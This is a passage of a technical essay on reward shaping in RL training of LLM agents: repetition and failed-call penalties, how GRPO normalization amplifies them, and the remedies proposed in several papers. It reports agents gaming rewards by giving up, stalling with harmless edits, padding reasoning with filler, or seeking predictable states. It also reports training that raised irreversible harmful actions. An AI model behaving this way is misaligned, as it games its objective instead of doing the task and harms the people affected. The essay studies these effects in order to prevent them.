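If r = 0.7, p₀ = 0.3, p₁ = 0.9 and R = 1, the threshold is 0.42. The threshold is the same for an agent that keeps retrying until the call works, because it needs 1/r retries on average. Most repetition penalties are smaller than this, so the best policy usually still includes a single useful retry.

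A repetition penalty can more easily discourage an agent from waiting for a slow job. Suppose an agent has to check the status of a software build 20 times, using nearly identical calls. If seeing the finished build raises its chance of success by 0.6, the penalty must stay below 0.6/20 = 0.03 per check for waiting to remain worthwhile.

The threshold also depends on what counts as a repeat. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes an agent when it receives an observation it has already seen in the same rollout. A successful retry returns a new observation, so only a second time-out is penalized. The threshold for one retry therefore becomes R·r·(p₁ − p₀)/(1 − r), which is 1.4 in the example instead of 0.42.

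The paper argues that this penalty does not conflict with gathering information, assuming that all failed actions return the same message and leave the state unchanged. These assumptions fit a game in which the agent tries to open a locked door without the key, but not a call that times out, because the service may recover before an identical second call. If it does, an agent that avoids the second call misses information.

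### When giving up pays

Failed-call and repetition penalties accumulate over a rollout, and an agent that answers at once avoids all of them. Suppose that a serious attempt at a hard task succeeds with probability p and incurs n penalties of size b on average, while an immediate guess almost never succeeds. The attempt is worthwhile only if:

p > n·b/R

With six penalties of 0.05 and R = 1, the agent should give up on every task that it has less than a 30% chance of solving. Harder tasks tend to need more attempts and to be solved less often, so they are the first ones the agent should give up on.

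This break-even point is especially a problem early in training. A model that now solves 5% of such tasks might reach 60% with practice. Trying is the best policy at 60%, where an attempt is worth 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, but at 5% an attempt is worth 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25, so giving up is better. Training may then eliminate the attempts the model needs to improve. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reduces this risk by weakening its penalty on tool use while accuracy is low. It still found that a moderate penalty improved performance, whereas very large ones could reduce accuracy.

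In the extreme case, success earns no reward (R = 0), so any penalty makes inaction the best policy. Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, penalizing each step that caused an error and giving no reward for finished proofs. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. This confirms the arithmetic, but developers rarely train with a penalty alone.

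When Li and Shi combined penalties with an outcome reward, the agent did not become passive. On command-line tasks, a penalty for destructive actions reduced rule violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The model solved only around a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, which is too few to tell whether the penalty prevented any successes. Li and Shi recommend penalizing specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking none.

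A developer can also penalize giving up. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that decides how long another model should reason. A penalty for exceeding the budget alone would encourage the controller to stop early on unsolved questions, so the method also penalizes wrong answers given before the budget runs out. Poolside's deduction for making too few tool calls works similarly.

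Such rules can create the opposite problem. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to correct its own images in up to three rounds. They deduct 0.5 if the model declares an image finished when an automatic checker still rejects it. Under their formula, a model that cannot fix the image can avoid the deduction by making harmless edits until the rounds run out. Wang and colleagues warn that bonuses given at every step can similarly make it worthwhile to delay the end of an episode.

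Another solution is to apply penalties only to successful rollouts. Zeng and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and deduct 0.05 per tool call from correct answers, for at most 16 calls. A correct answer with 16 calls still earns 0.2, and a wrong answer earns −1 however many calls the agent made, so trying never scores worse than giving up. The deduction can still favour a strategy that makes fewer calls but succeeds less often.

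### Capping the total penalty

Many developers try to keep the total penalty below R so that every successful rollout scores higher than every failed one. RetroAgent comes close to this design. A completed plan earns 1.0 minus two penalties, each capped at 0.3, for using the reaction-prediction model too often and for planning too many reaction steps. With both penalties at their caps, a success still scores 0.4, against −1.0 for an ordinary failure. RetroAgent also deducts 0.05, with no cap, for each turn with a tool error or no valid call, but it would take 28 such turns to close the remaining gap of 1.4.

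The cap ensures that every successful rollout scores higher than every failed one, but the best policy is the one with the highest average reward. Suppose R = 1 and one strategy succeeds with probability 0.60 and has an expected penalty of 0.20, while another succeeds with probability 0.45 and has no penalty. The first averages 0.40 and the second 0.45, so the second is the better policy even though it succeeds less often. The earlier tool, with a failure rate of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.5, produces the first strategy's expected penalty of 0.20. Its worst success scores 0.5 and its best failure scores 0, so every success still scores higher than every failure. Over 100 tasks, however, an agent that abandons the tool loses 15 successes worth 1 each and avoids 40 penalties of 0.5 each, for a net gain of 5.

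The same can happen under RetroAgent's formula. A broad search that completes 60% of plans and uses the prediction model at least 35 times reaches the cap on that penalty. Each success then earns 0.7, so the average reward is 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.02. A narrower search that completes 52% with no penalties has a higher average, 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. Zhu and colleagues want the agent to search efficiently, so they may accept fewer completed plans in exchange for less computation.

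Capping the total penalty at C limits the loss in success rate. Switching from the most successful policy to another can then reduce the average penalty per rollout by at most C, so the policy that is best under the penalized reward has a success rate at most C/R below the highest possible. With R = 1, a cap of 0.1 could lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. The cap would have to be below 0.01 to protect a one-point advantage in success rate.

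A cap below R is enough in one case, when the agent's choices fully determine the outcome. The highest-scoring rollout for a solvable task is then always a success, and the best policy produces it every time. This condition doesn't hold if tools fail at random. Even with predictable tools, it doesn't hold if a model has to apply one policy to thousands of unfamiliar problems, because the model cannot predict which rollout will succeed.

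### Rewarding good habits

A bonus for an apparently good habit, such as checking an answer before submitting it, can change the best policy in the same way. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) studies a controller that decides what an agent does next while the language model stays fixed. The controller chooses among seven operations, including calling a tool, checking, revising and submitting. Proposition 1 of the paper states that in at least one such task, a bonus for an action pattern changes the best policy.

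The proof uses a task with a single decision. SUBMIT always leads to a good final state with a score of 1, and CHECK always leads to a bad one with a score of 0, so the best policy is to submit. If choosing CHECK also earns a bonus λ greater than 1, checking earns λ in total while submitting still earns 1. The best policy is then to check, even though this still leads to the bad final state.

This example is extreme because the proof needs only one counterexample. In practice, a much smaller bonus can change the best policy. An agent might succeed 97% of the time when it submits directly but 95% when it checks first, because it sometimes abandons a correct answer after checking. Any bonus for checking above 0.02 would then make checking the better policy.

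Yi and Song therefore trained the controller only on the final task score. They also measured how often it checked, revised or stopped too early, but only for analysis. Without a bonus for checking, the controller still learned to check more often. Across six test domains, the number of episodes with a check rose from 1 to 113 of 1,080. On retail customer-service tasks, the share of episodes in which it checked before submitting rose from zero to 17.2%, and its average score rose from 0.337 to 0.519. Forcing a check before every submission improved the score by only 0.001, so the gain did not come from checking alone.

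Training on the final score did not produce good habits on every kind of task. On research questions, the controller checked more often, but premature submissions also rose by 25 percentage points and the score fell slightly. The 10-point gain on coding tasks is weaker evidence for leaving out bonuses, because the program that scored those tasks already gave credit for testing and checking.

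## What group-normalised training does to a penalty

The thresholds in the previous section assume that training moves the agent toward the highest average reward. GRPO does this only roughly, because it rescales the rewards within each group. If a group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's G rewards, and ε is a tiny constant, such as 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. If the rewards differ at all, the squared advantages in a group add up to about G. A group whose rewards differ only by a penalty of 0.001 therefore has advantages as large overall as a group in which half the rollouts solve the task.

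### One penalty in two groups of eight

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail and earn 0, and one of them also loses 0.1 for a failed call. The mean is −0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033. The penalized rollout's advantage is −0.0875/0.033, or about −2.65, and the other seven each get +0.38. A penalty of 0.01 would give the same advantages, because the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, a single penalized rollout in an otherwise uniform group of G rollouts gets an advantage of −√(G − 1).

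Now suppose four of the eight succeed, and one of the successes carries the 0.1 penalty. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0.9 and four zeros, with a mean of 0.4875 and a standard deviation of 0.488. The penalized success gets an advantage of +0.84, compared with +1.05 for the other successes and −1.00 for the failures. The gap between penalized and unpenalized successes is therefore about 0.2. In the group where everything failed, the same penalty produced a gap of 3.0, about 15 times as large.

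If all eight rollouts succeed, the penalized one again gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a wrong answer would get if it were the only failure among eight. Training then makes this correct solution less likely because of one failed call.

When every attempt in a group has the same outcome, a penalty provides the whole training signal. Such groups are common. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, 66% of its groups of eight attempts contain no success, and at a 95% success rate the same share contain no failure. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that, for agents that operate phone apps, groups with identical rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more frequent.

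Keeping the penalty small does not prevent this. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) points out that even when a bonus is too small to change which answers rank highest, its weight cancels if every response in a group gives the same answer, and the advantages are as large as usual. The caps described earlier have the same limitation because they restrict the penalty's size but not its effect on the advantage.

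The cancellation can reverse the earlier thresholds. Suppose direct answers never solve a task, while using a tool solves it 5% of the time. The tool also returns an error in 40% of attempts, independently of success, and each error is penalised by 0.05. Using the tool earns an average reward of 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so it is the better strategy. Early in training, a group might contain one rollout that tries the tool and seven that answer directly. The tool rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 if it succeeds (5% of the time) and −2.65 if it fails with an error (38% of the time). Its average advantage is −0.87, so training discourages tool use. A penalty of 0.001 would give the same result.

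Group normalisation can also reward giving up. If eight rollouts all fail a hard task, and seven are penalised for one failed call each while the eighth guesses immediately, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65.

### What happens when a small term dominates

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a small added reward on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks where success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step, the agent predicted its next observation and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. By the end of training, the baseline agent without this reward solved 49.5% of tasks, while the agent with it solved 1.0% and made perfectly accurate predictions. It had learned to stay in situations where it could easily predict what came next. Lowering the weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 led to the same collapse. In groups where every attempt failed, advantages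 were about 7 to 9 at all three weights.

Those advantages are larger than should be possible with a group of four rollouts. The training code computed the mean and standard deviation over the individual steps of all four rollouts. This gives up to 200 values instead of four, which raises the largest possible advantage from 1.5 to about 14. A penalty that applies to only a few steps can therefore have a larger effect in such code than in the examples above.

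Wang's healthy baseline runs also carried a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, with the same division, so amplification alone does not ruin training. Wang argues that an added term is dangerous if it keeps varying between rollouts while it dominates the group. An agent can learn to avoid invalid actions, after which the penalty no longer varies, but the prediction reward kept varying as long as the agent visited different situations.

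Wang also tried random rewards that the agent could not influence, with the same spread. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent did not collapse. Penalties for errors from an unreliable service are probably closest to this case. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so random penalties do the most damage where outcomes are nearly uniform.

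### Why a larger penalty may not help

When a group has mixed outcomes, a larger penalty has more effect, but no advantage in a group of eight can fall below −2.65. If the penalized success in the second example loses 10 instead of 0.1, its advantage is −2.62. The group's mean also falls below zero, so the four failures now get an advantage of +0.24 and training makes them more likely. The gap in advantage between an unpenalized success and a failure shrinks from 2.05 to 0.32.

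This matters when a penalty reflects a real downside. Dong and colleagues built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 tool-use tasks with harmless requests, such as deleting old database tables. In about 12% of episodes, a hidden hazard makes acting directly likely to cause irreversible damage. The agent can check for the hazard first, but checking slightly reduces its reward.

Before training, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6% of the hazardous episodes. Training with GRPO raised this to 99.7%. Multiplying all negative rewards by 4 gave 98.6%, and multiplying them by 8 gave 94.3%. On all three models tested, the eightfold penalty still left the agent more harmful than before training. When a group contains an accident, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards largely cancels the increase in the penalty. In a group without an accident, the penalty has no effect, and the rollouts that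 check score slightly below those that do not. The division then amplifies this difference.

Dong and colleagues' alternative, TAP, gives extra weight to the worst rollouts in each group. If z_i is the ordinary GRPO advantage, TAP uses:

A_i = 1 − G·exp(−2z_i) / Σ_j exp(−2z_j)

Harm on SafeTask fell to 66.5% for Qwen3-8B, and the agent still completed 99.0% of the tasks that had no hazard. But this formula makes the problem worse for a small shaping penalty. In the group of eight failures, the rollout with the 0.1 deduction would get an advantage of −6.9 instead of −2.65.

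### Potential-based terms within a group

A potential-based term with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to the total reward of every rollout in a group, by the telescoping proof. The group mean shifts by the same constant, so the advantages don't change.

If the shaping term uses a discount below 1 while the training code adds up rewards without discounting, the total over a rollout of T turns is instead:

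−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)·[Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_{T−1})]

The second part differs between rollouts. In the earlier five-turn example of a repetition penalty with a refund, the potentials before the last turn were 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. With γ = 0.99, the repeats add a net reward of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If all eight rollouts in the group fail and the other seven contain no repeats, this rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. The intended penalty therefore rewards repetition. A discount of 0.999 would shrink the reward, but normalisation would scale it up to the same advantage.

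A correctly built potential can affect learning if each turn receives separate credit, such as the sum of rewards from that turn onwards. With γ = 1, turn t then receives the outcome reward minus Φ(s_t), where s_t is the state before the turn, so the potential serves as a baseline. If Φ(s_t) is a good estimate of the agent's chance of success from s_t, the turn gets credit for doing better than expected from that point, even if the whole group started badly.

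This no longer works if each turn receives only its own shaping term. Wang's prediction reward had a similar form, since it rewarded changes in a score. The changes in any rollout summed to at most 0.1, but the code normalized the individual steps, so the small sum gave no protection. The reward also lacked the full guarantee because its potential depended on the model's own predictions.

### Removing the division or skipping groups

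Several methods change how GRPO scales its rewards. The table applies them to the two groups of eight, with a penalty of 0.1 on one rollout.

| Method | All fail: penalized / others | Four succeed: penalized success / other successes / failures |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −2.65 / +0.38 | +0.84 / +1.05 / −1.00 |
| No division by the standard deviation | −0.09 / +0.01 | +0.41 / +0.51 / −0.49 |
| Groups with uniform outcomes skipped | no update | +0.84 / +1.05 / −1.00 |
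| Outcome and penalty normalized separately | −2.65 / +0.38 | −1.65 / +1.38 / −0.62 |
| The same, with the penalty's advantage multiplied by 0.1 | −0.26 / +0.04 | +0.74 / +1.04 / −0.96 |

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes the division. The penalty then makes a difference of exactly 0.1 in both groups, so its size matters again and the thresholds from the previous section apply. In a uniform group, the penalty is still the only signal, but a weak one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group mean changes only the effective learning rate compared with an ordinary policy gradient, while the division changes what training optimizes.

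Cursor trains its coding agent without the division because, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, small differences in behaviour otherwise get "massively upweighted" when every rollout in a group is equally correct.

In Wang's experiment, removing the division raised the success rate of the agent with the prediction reward from 1.0% to 51.6%. It also seemed to help without that reward. The success rate at the end of training rose only from 49.5% to 52.6%, but in a separate evaluation on 140 games it rose from 42.9% to 57.9%. This comparison used one training run of each kind.

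In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result from removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, 76.3% of the model's outputs on a tool-calling test had the correct format. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%. They attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the model needed the division to learn the format, because dividing amplified the format reward in groups with similar correctness.

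Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, found that dividing by each group's standard deviation improved results at 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion. They argue that the division adapts the step size to each prompt, which speeds up learning when the spread of rewards differs between prompts. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helped with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones. An outcome reward based on tests is usually sparse and fairly reliable, but adding penalties for tool errors makes the total reward denser and often noisier, which strengthens the case for removing the division.

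As a compromise, *TRiMS* (2026) subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole training batch. A penalty of 0.1 then has the same effect in every group of that batch, and the overall scale of the advantages stays stable.

DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation but skips groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. The check has to use accuracy alone, because if it used the total reward, a penalty on one rollout would let such a group through. Wang tested a version that skipped all-failed groups. It prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%, about 10 points below the baseline. Skipping removed between 23% and 77% of the training samples at each step. Some amplification also remains, because a group with only one success still has a small standard deviation.

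### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO adds up the reward terms before normalizing, so the term that varies most within a group has the most influence on the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that for uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98.

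In the MO-GRPO paper, a Llama model was trained with GRPO to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score, and the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters because the readability metric scored such output highly. A judge model preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward within the group before adding them up, the figure was 68.8%. Removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gave 42.6%.

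GDPO does the same and then rescales the sums over the whole batch. Liu and colleagues proposed it because GRPO loses information when it normalizes a sum of rewards. With two rollouts, total rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the second rollout satisfies one requirement in the first case and two in the second. On the tool-calling test, GDPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains for a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller.

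The developers in these experiments wanted both rewards for their own sake. A shaping penalty, by contrast, should have much less influence than the outcome reward, but separate normalization gives the two equal influence by default. In the table, the correct rollout with one failed call then gets −1.65, lower than the −0.62 of the failed rollouts. Reducing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 would not change this. The developer has to apply the weight after normalizing, as in the table's last row. The penalty then has the same limited effect in both groups, but that effect still depends on how many rollouts incur the penalty rather than on its size.

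When Wang normalized the prediction reward separately and limited its contribution, the agent did not collapse, but its success rate was 31.2%, well below the baseline. Wang describes the method as a capped version of the same amplifier.

Weights can also have less effect than developers expect when one reward is much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards for correct answers and for answers under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. When every rollout in a group fails, they all receive a length reward of zero, so normalisation has no differences in length reward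 to amplify.

### Credit for turns and tokens

Separate normalization does not identify the turn in which a fault occurred. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) criticizes GDPO because it sums the rewards for individual turns before normalizing them, which penalizes the whole rollout for one bad turn.

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CodeDance*, give separate credit to each turn. Their agent answers questions about images by writing Python code, for example to crop a picture or count objects. A turn whose code fails to run receives −0.5, and every other turn receives 0. Each turn also inherits a fifth of the next turn's total:

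R_m = r_m + 0.2·R_{m+1}

Here r_m is the penalty for turn m. If turns 2 and 3 of a four-turn rollout fail, the totals for turns 1 to 4 are −0.12, −0.6, −0.5 and 0. Discounting this steeply suits coding errors, because their cause is usually in the same turn. Song and colleagues subtract the batch mean from these totals, divide by the batch standard deviation, and add the result to the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage.

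Dividing by the batch's standard deviation cancels the penalty's size, so the choice of −0.5 has no effect. The normalised penalty depends on how often code fails. Leaving aside the inherited part, a failing turn gets about −2 if 20% of turns fail and about −7 if 2% do. Each failure is therefore penalised more heavily as the agent fails less often, which could make the agent too cautious about running code late in training.

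Adding the turn-level penalty raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 67.5% to 68.1%, with gains on five and losses on two. Song and colleagues also report that, without the penalty, far more of the agent's code failed to run and the agent's outputs lost variety sooner. The evidence that the penalty reduces coding errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps the agent find correct answers.

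CodeDance also adds a reward for the share of a rollout's tool calls that succeed. Its weight is about 0.68 (halved for wrong answers) when the whole group fails, and about −0.08 when the whole group succeeds, so that the agent uses tools mainly on hard questions. This reward goes through ordinary GRPO normalization, which cancels the weight's size and keeps only its sign when a group's rollouts all succeed or all fail. The mild discouragement intended for tool use on easy questions can therefore be as strong as the encouragement on hard ones.

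*ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a still finer adjustment, varying the weight of the advantage across the tokens of a tool call. Format markers and tool names get more weight at first, and the weight then shifts towards arguments and reasoning. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on multi-turn tool calling from 14.5% with GRPO to 16.0%. The weights are always positive, so they can concentrate an update on the relevant tokens but cannot correct an advantage that has the wrong sign. If a small penalty has turned a correct rollout's advantage negative, training still makes all of its tokens less likely.

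## Penalties for repetition

An agent can repeat text or tool calls. It may write the same phrase or passage again, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. A repeated call has the same tool name and arguments as an earlier one, and it may be sensible if the result could have changed. Repeating a failed call is harder to justify, because the agent has already seen it return an error. The effect of a penalty depends on which of these kinds of repetition its detector counts, and most detectors also count some repetition that helps the agent.

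### How often agents repeat failed calls

Gumaan measured repetition in complete rollouts as well as in the fixed test described earlier. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters attempted 24 simulated office tasks, such as looking up a contact or writing a file. It had at most six steps per task and always chose its most probable token. With the standard harness, 31% of its failed actions were exact copies of an action that had already failed in the same rollout. Gumaan then changed what the model saw after a failure, or what it could write next:

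| Change to the harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Rollouts that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Decoder blocks failed calls | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Short description replaces the failed call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Description and decoder block together | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Harness deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |

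Telling the model not to repeat itself had no clear effect on repetition. On matched tasks, the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 44 percentage points to a rise of 12. The instruction did help the model solve more tasks and cut its average output from 67 tokens to 47, but Gumaan does not claim to know why.

The decoder block worked much better against repetition. It forbids only the last token of a failed call, once the model has written the rest of that call, so the model can still write a corrected call that begins the same way. The model did not get around the block by reordering arguments, since the repeat rate stayed the same when Gumaan sorted the arguments before comparing calls. The few remaining repeats were strings that the parser could not read as calls.

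Deleting the failed step made repetition far worse. The model's input was then the same as before the failure, and a model that always picks its most probable token produces the same output from the same input. Random sampling would weaken this effect.

With the decoder block, the model repeated itself much less but solved no more tasks. A training penalty could have the same result, so a falling repeat rate does not by itself show that an agent has improved. The model had other problems, including that 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a call. The experiment covers one very small model and few tasks, and a larger model might make better use of the steps it saves.

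Loops also get harder to leave as they go on. In two small models, a call that had failed twice was on average about 28 times as likely to recur, word for word, as a call that had failed once, and a call that had failed three times was about 56 times as likely. This is a reason to discourage repetition early. But the first retry is also the one most likely to be useful, for example after a time-out, so a penalty that starts there can discourage useful retries.

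### Detecting repeated text

Most text detectors count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVL-Guard Pro*, train an agent that uses tools to find forgeries in images, video and text. Their penalty uses sequences of three tokens:

R_rep = −1.0 × (1 − U/T)

To calculate the penalty, a program moves a three-token window along the generated text one token at a time and records each 3-gram. It then divides the number of different 3-grams, U, by the total number of 3-grams, T.

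If each word is a token, the nine-word text "run the tests again and run the tests again" contains seven 3-grams. Only five are different, because "run the tests" and "the tests again" each occur twice. The penalty is therefore −(1 − 5/7), or about −0.29. Shen and colleagues give a reward of up to 1 for the task and 0.2 for correct formatting, so this penalty would be larger than the formatting reward. A model that wrote one word 100 times would produce 98 identical 3-grams and receive a penalty of about −0.99.

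Short n-grams recur in almost any long text, so this measure partly penalizes length. Tool calls raise the penalty further because their syntax has to repeat. Suppose each turn contains 60 tokens of new reasoning and 20 tokens of fixed call syntax. With two turns, 18 of the 158 3-grams are repeats, giving a penalty of 0.11. With ten turns, 162 of 798 are repeats, and the penalty is 0.20. The agent loses more reward the more it uses its tools, even though it never repeats a thought or an argument. A developer can avoid this by removing the call syntax before counting.

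*Perceive, Interact, Reason* combines several detectors to penalize its agent for repeating characters, words and long passages. A simple detector of this kind deducts a fixed amount of reward when the text exceeds a fixed limit, such as five identical words in a row. This catches a model that has started writing "the the the", and ordinary prose rarely triggers it. The paper's penalty for repeated sentences takes the number of turns into account, because an agent that inspects six parts of a map will naturally begin several turns in a similar way. Without this adjustment, it would lose more reward than an agent that looked only once.

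### Detecting repeated calls

Comparing calls is more exact than comparing text. The program parses each call into a tool name and arguments, puts the arguments in a standard order, and checks whether the call matches an earlier one. The developer still has to decide which matches count as repetition. The table applies four rules to an agent fixing a bug.

| Turn | Call | Result | Matches any earlier call | Matches the previous call | Matches a call that returned an error | Same result as an earlier turn |
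|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | 2 tests fail | | | | |
| 2 | Edit dates.py | Saved | | | | |
| 3 | Run the tests | 1 test fails | repeat | | | |
| 4 | Open utils.py | File not found | | | | |
| 5 | Open utils.py | File not found | repeat | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| 6 | Open util.py | File not found | | | | repeat |

Only turn 5 is clearly a waste. The broadest rule, which compares each call with all earlier ones, also penalizes turn 3, where the agent checks whether its edit worked. A rule that compares results avoids that mistake but penalizes turn 6, where the agent reasonably tries another spelling of the file name. At 0.1 per repeat, either rule would deduct 0.2 from a rollout with only one pointless call.

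The two narrower rules give the right result here, but they also have gaps. A rule that compares each call only with the previous one misses an agent that alternates between two useless commands. Requiring three identical calls in a row would avoid penalizing a single retry, but it would miss the same alternation. The rule about errors depends on what the harness counts as an error. Many test programs exit with an error code when a test fails, even though the program itself ran correctly. If the harness records that as a failed call, the rule penalizes the agent at turn 3 for running the tests again.

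### A length reward that led to padding

An influential early repetition penalty for reasoning models was a response to a side effect of another reward-shaping term. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to solve mathematics problems without tools. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's reasoning outgrew the length limit, and accuracy during training fell to almost zero.

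They therefore made the reward depend on length. A correct answer earned between 2 and 1, with shorter answers earning more. A wrong answer of length L earned:

−5 × (1 + cos(πL/L_max))

Yeo and colleagues wanted the model to think for longer when it was unlikely to be right, so they penalized short wrong answers more than long ones. The reward for a wrong answer is −10 at zero length, −5 at half the maximum output length (L_max) and close to 0 just below L_max. An output that reaches L_max receives a penalty of 10. At first this stabilized both length and accuracy. But a model that cannot solve a problem can also raise its reward by writing filler, and with enough training the model padded its reasoning on hard questions with repeated text. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer different approaches.

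The repetition penalty they added applies to individual tokens. A program moves a 40-token window along the output, and whenever the window matches an earlier one, each of its 40 tokens gets a reward of −0.05. A token that falls in several overlapping matches is penalized only once, and the first copy of a passage is not penalized. With a three-word window, the example about running the tests would receive a penalty of 0.05 on each of the last four words. With the 40-token window, it would receive none. Matches of that length are rare in normal reasoning, so stock phrases mostly go unpenalized.

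Yeo and colleagues also limited how far the penalty spreads to earlier text. They used PPO, an algorithm that can calculate a separate advantage for each token from the rewards that follow it, and gave the repetition penalty its own discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, a token 100 places before a repeated passage receives about 37% of the penalty received by the passage's first token, and a token 500 places before it receives less than 1%. Without discounting, 7,000 repeated tokens would subtract 350 from the return of every token before them, far more than the correctness reward could offset.

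Adding the penalty raised accuracy on the test benchmarks and shortened the reasoning. Yeo and colleagues also found that it worked better on the repeated tokens than as one deduction for the whole output. Their results for different discounts show a smaller and less regular benefit from keeping the penalty local:

| Discount on the repetition penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
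|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |

A mild discount did best on three of the four benchmarks. The steeper discount helped on MATH-500, which resembles the training problems, but did worse than no discount on the other three. Discounting the correctness reward at 0.99 as well cut accuracy on MATH-500 to 47.9%, below the 50.4% the model had scored before reinforcement learning. Early steps towards a correct answer then got almost no credit, and the model began to abandon approaches too quickly.

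The experiment is good evidence that a repetition penalty can stop padding when another reward encourages it, but weaker evidence for adding one to a system that has no length reward. The length reward and the repetition penalty also need tuning together. When more answers were wrong, the length reward encouraged long outputs more strongly, and Yeo and colleagues needed a stronger repetition penalty to counter it. A penalty weight that suits the start of training may therefore be too high once accuracy improves.

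### A penalty that lowered accuracy

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, borrowed the idea while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason briefly, and got a much worse result. Their method records the shortest correct answer the model has found for each problem and rewards correct answers that are shorter still. In an appendix, they report adding a penalty equal to the share of tokens in repeated 3-grams, with a weight of 1.0.

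| Benchmark | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with it | Average tokens without it | Average tokens with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.1% | 73.6% | 661 | 404 |
| MATH500 (harder problems) | 81.1% | 73.1% | 2,978 | 2,782 |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 26.6% | 17.7% | 8,171 | 6,996 |

Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong, and suggest longer n-grams and a lower weight. Under their reward formula, the penalty could, for example, make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Without the penalty, a correct answer always scores at least 0.3 and a wrong one at most 0. But if a correct answer is twice as long as the shortest known one and half of its tokens are in repeated 3-grams, a penalty of 0.5 lowers its score from 0.3 to −0.2. A short wrong answer with a tenth of its tokens in repeated 3-grams scores −0.1, so training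 would favour the wrong answer. Repeated 3-grams are common in mathematics, where the same expression often appears on consecutive lines.

GRPO may have made this problem worse, because Huang and colleagues sampled only two answers per question. If their code uses the standard normalization, training would reinforce the wrong answer in the example, whose reward was 0.1 higher than the other answer's, as strongly as a correct answer whose reward was 1 higher.

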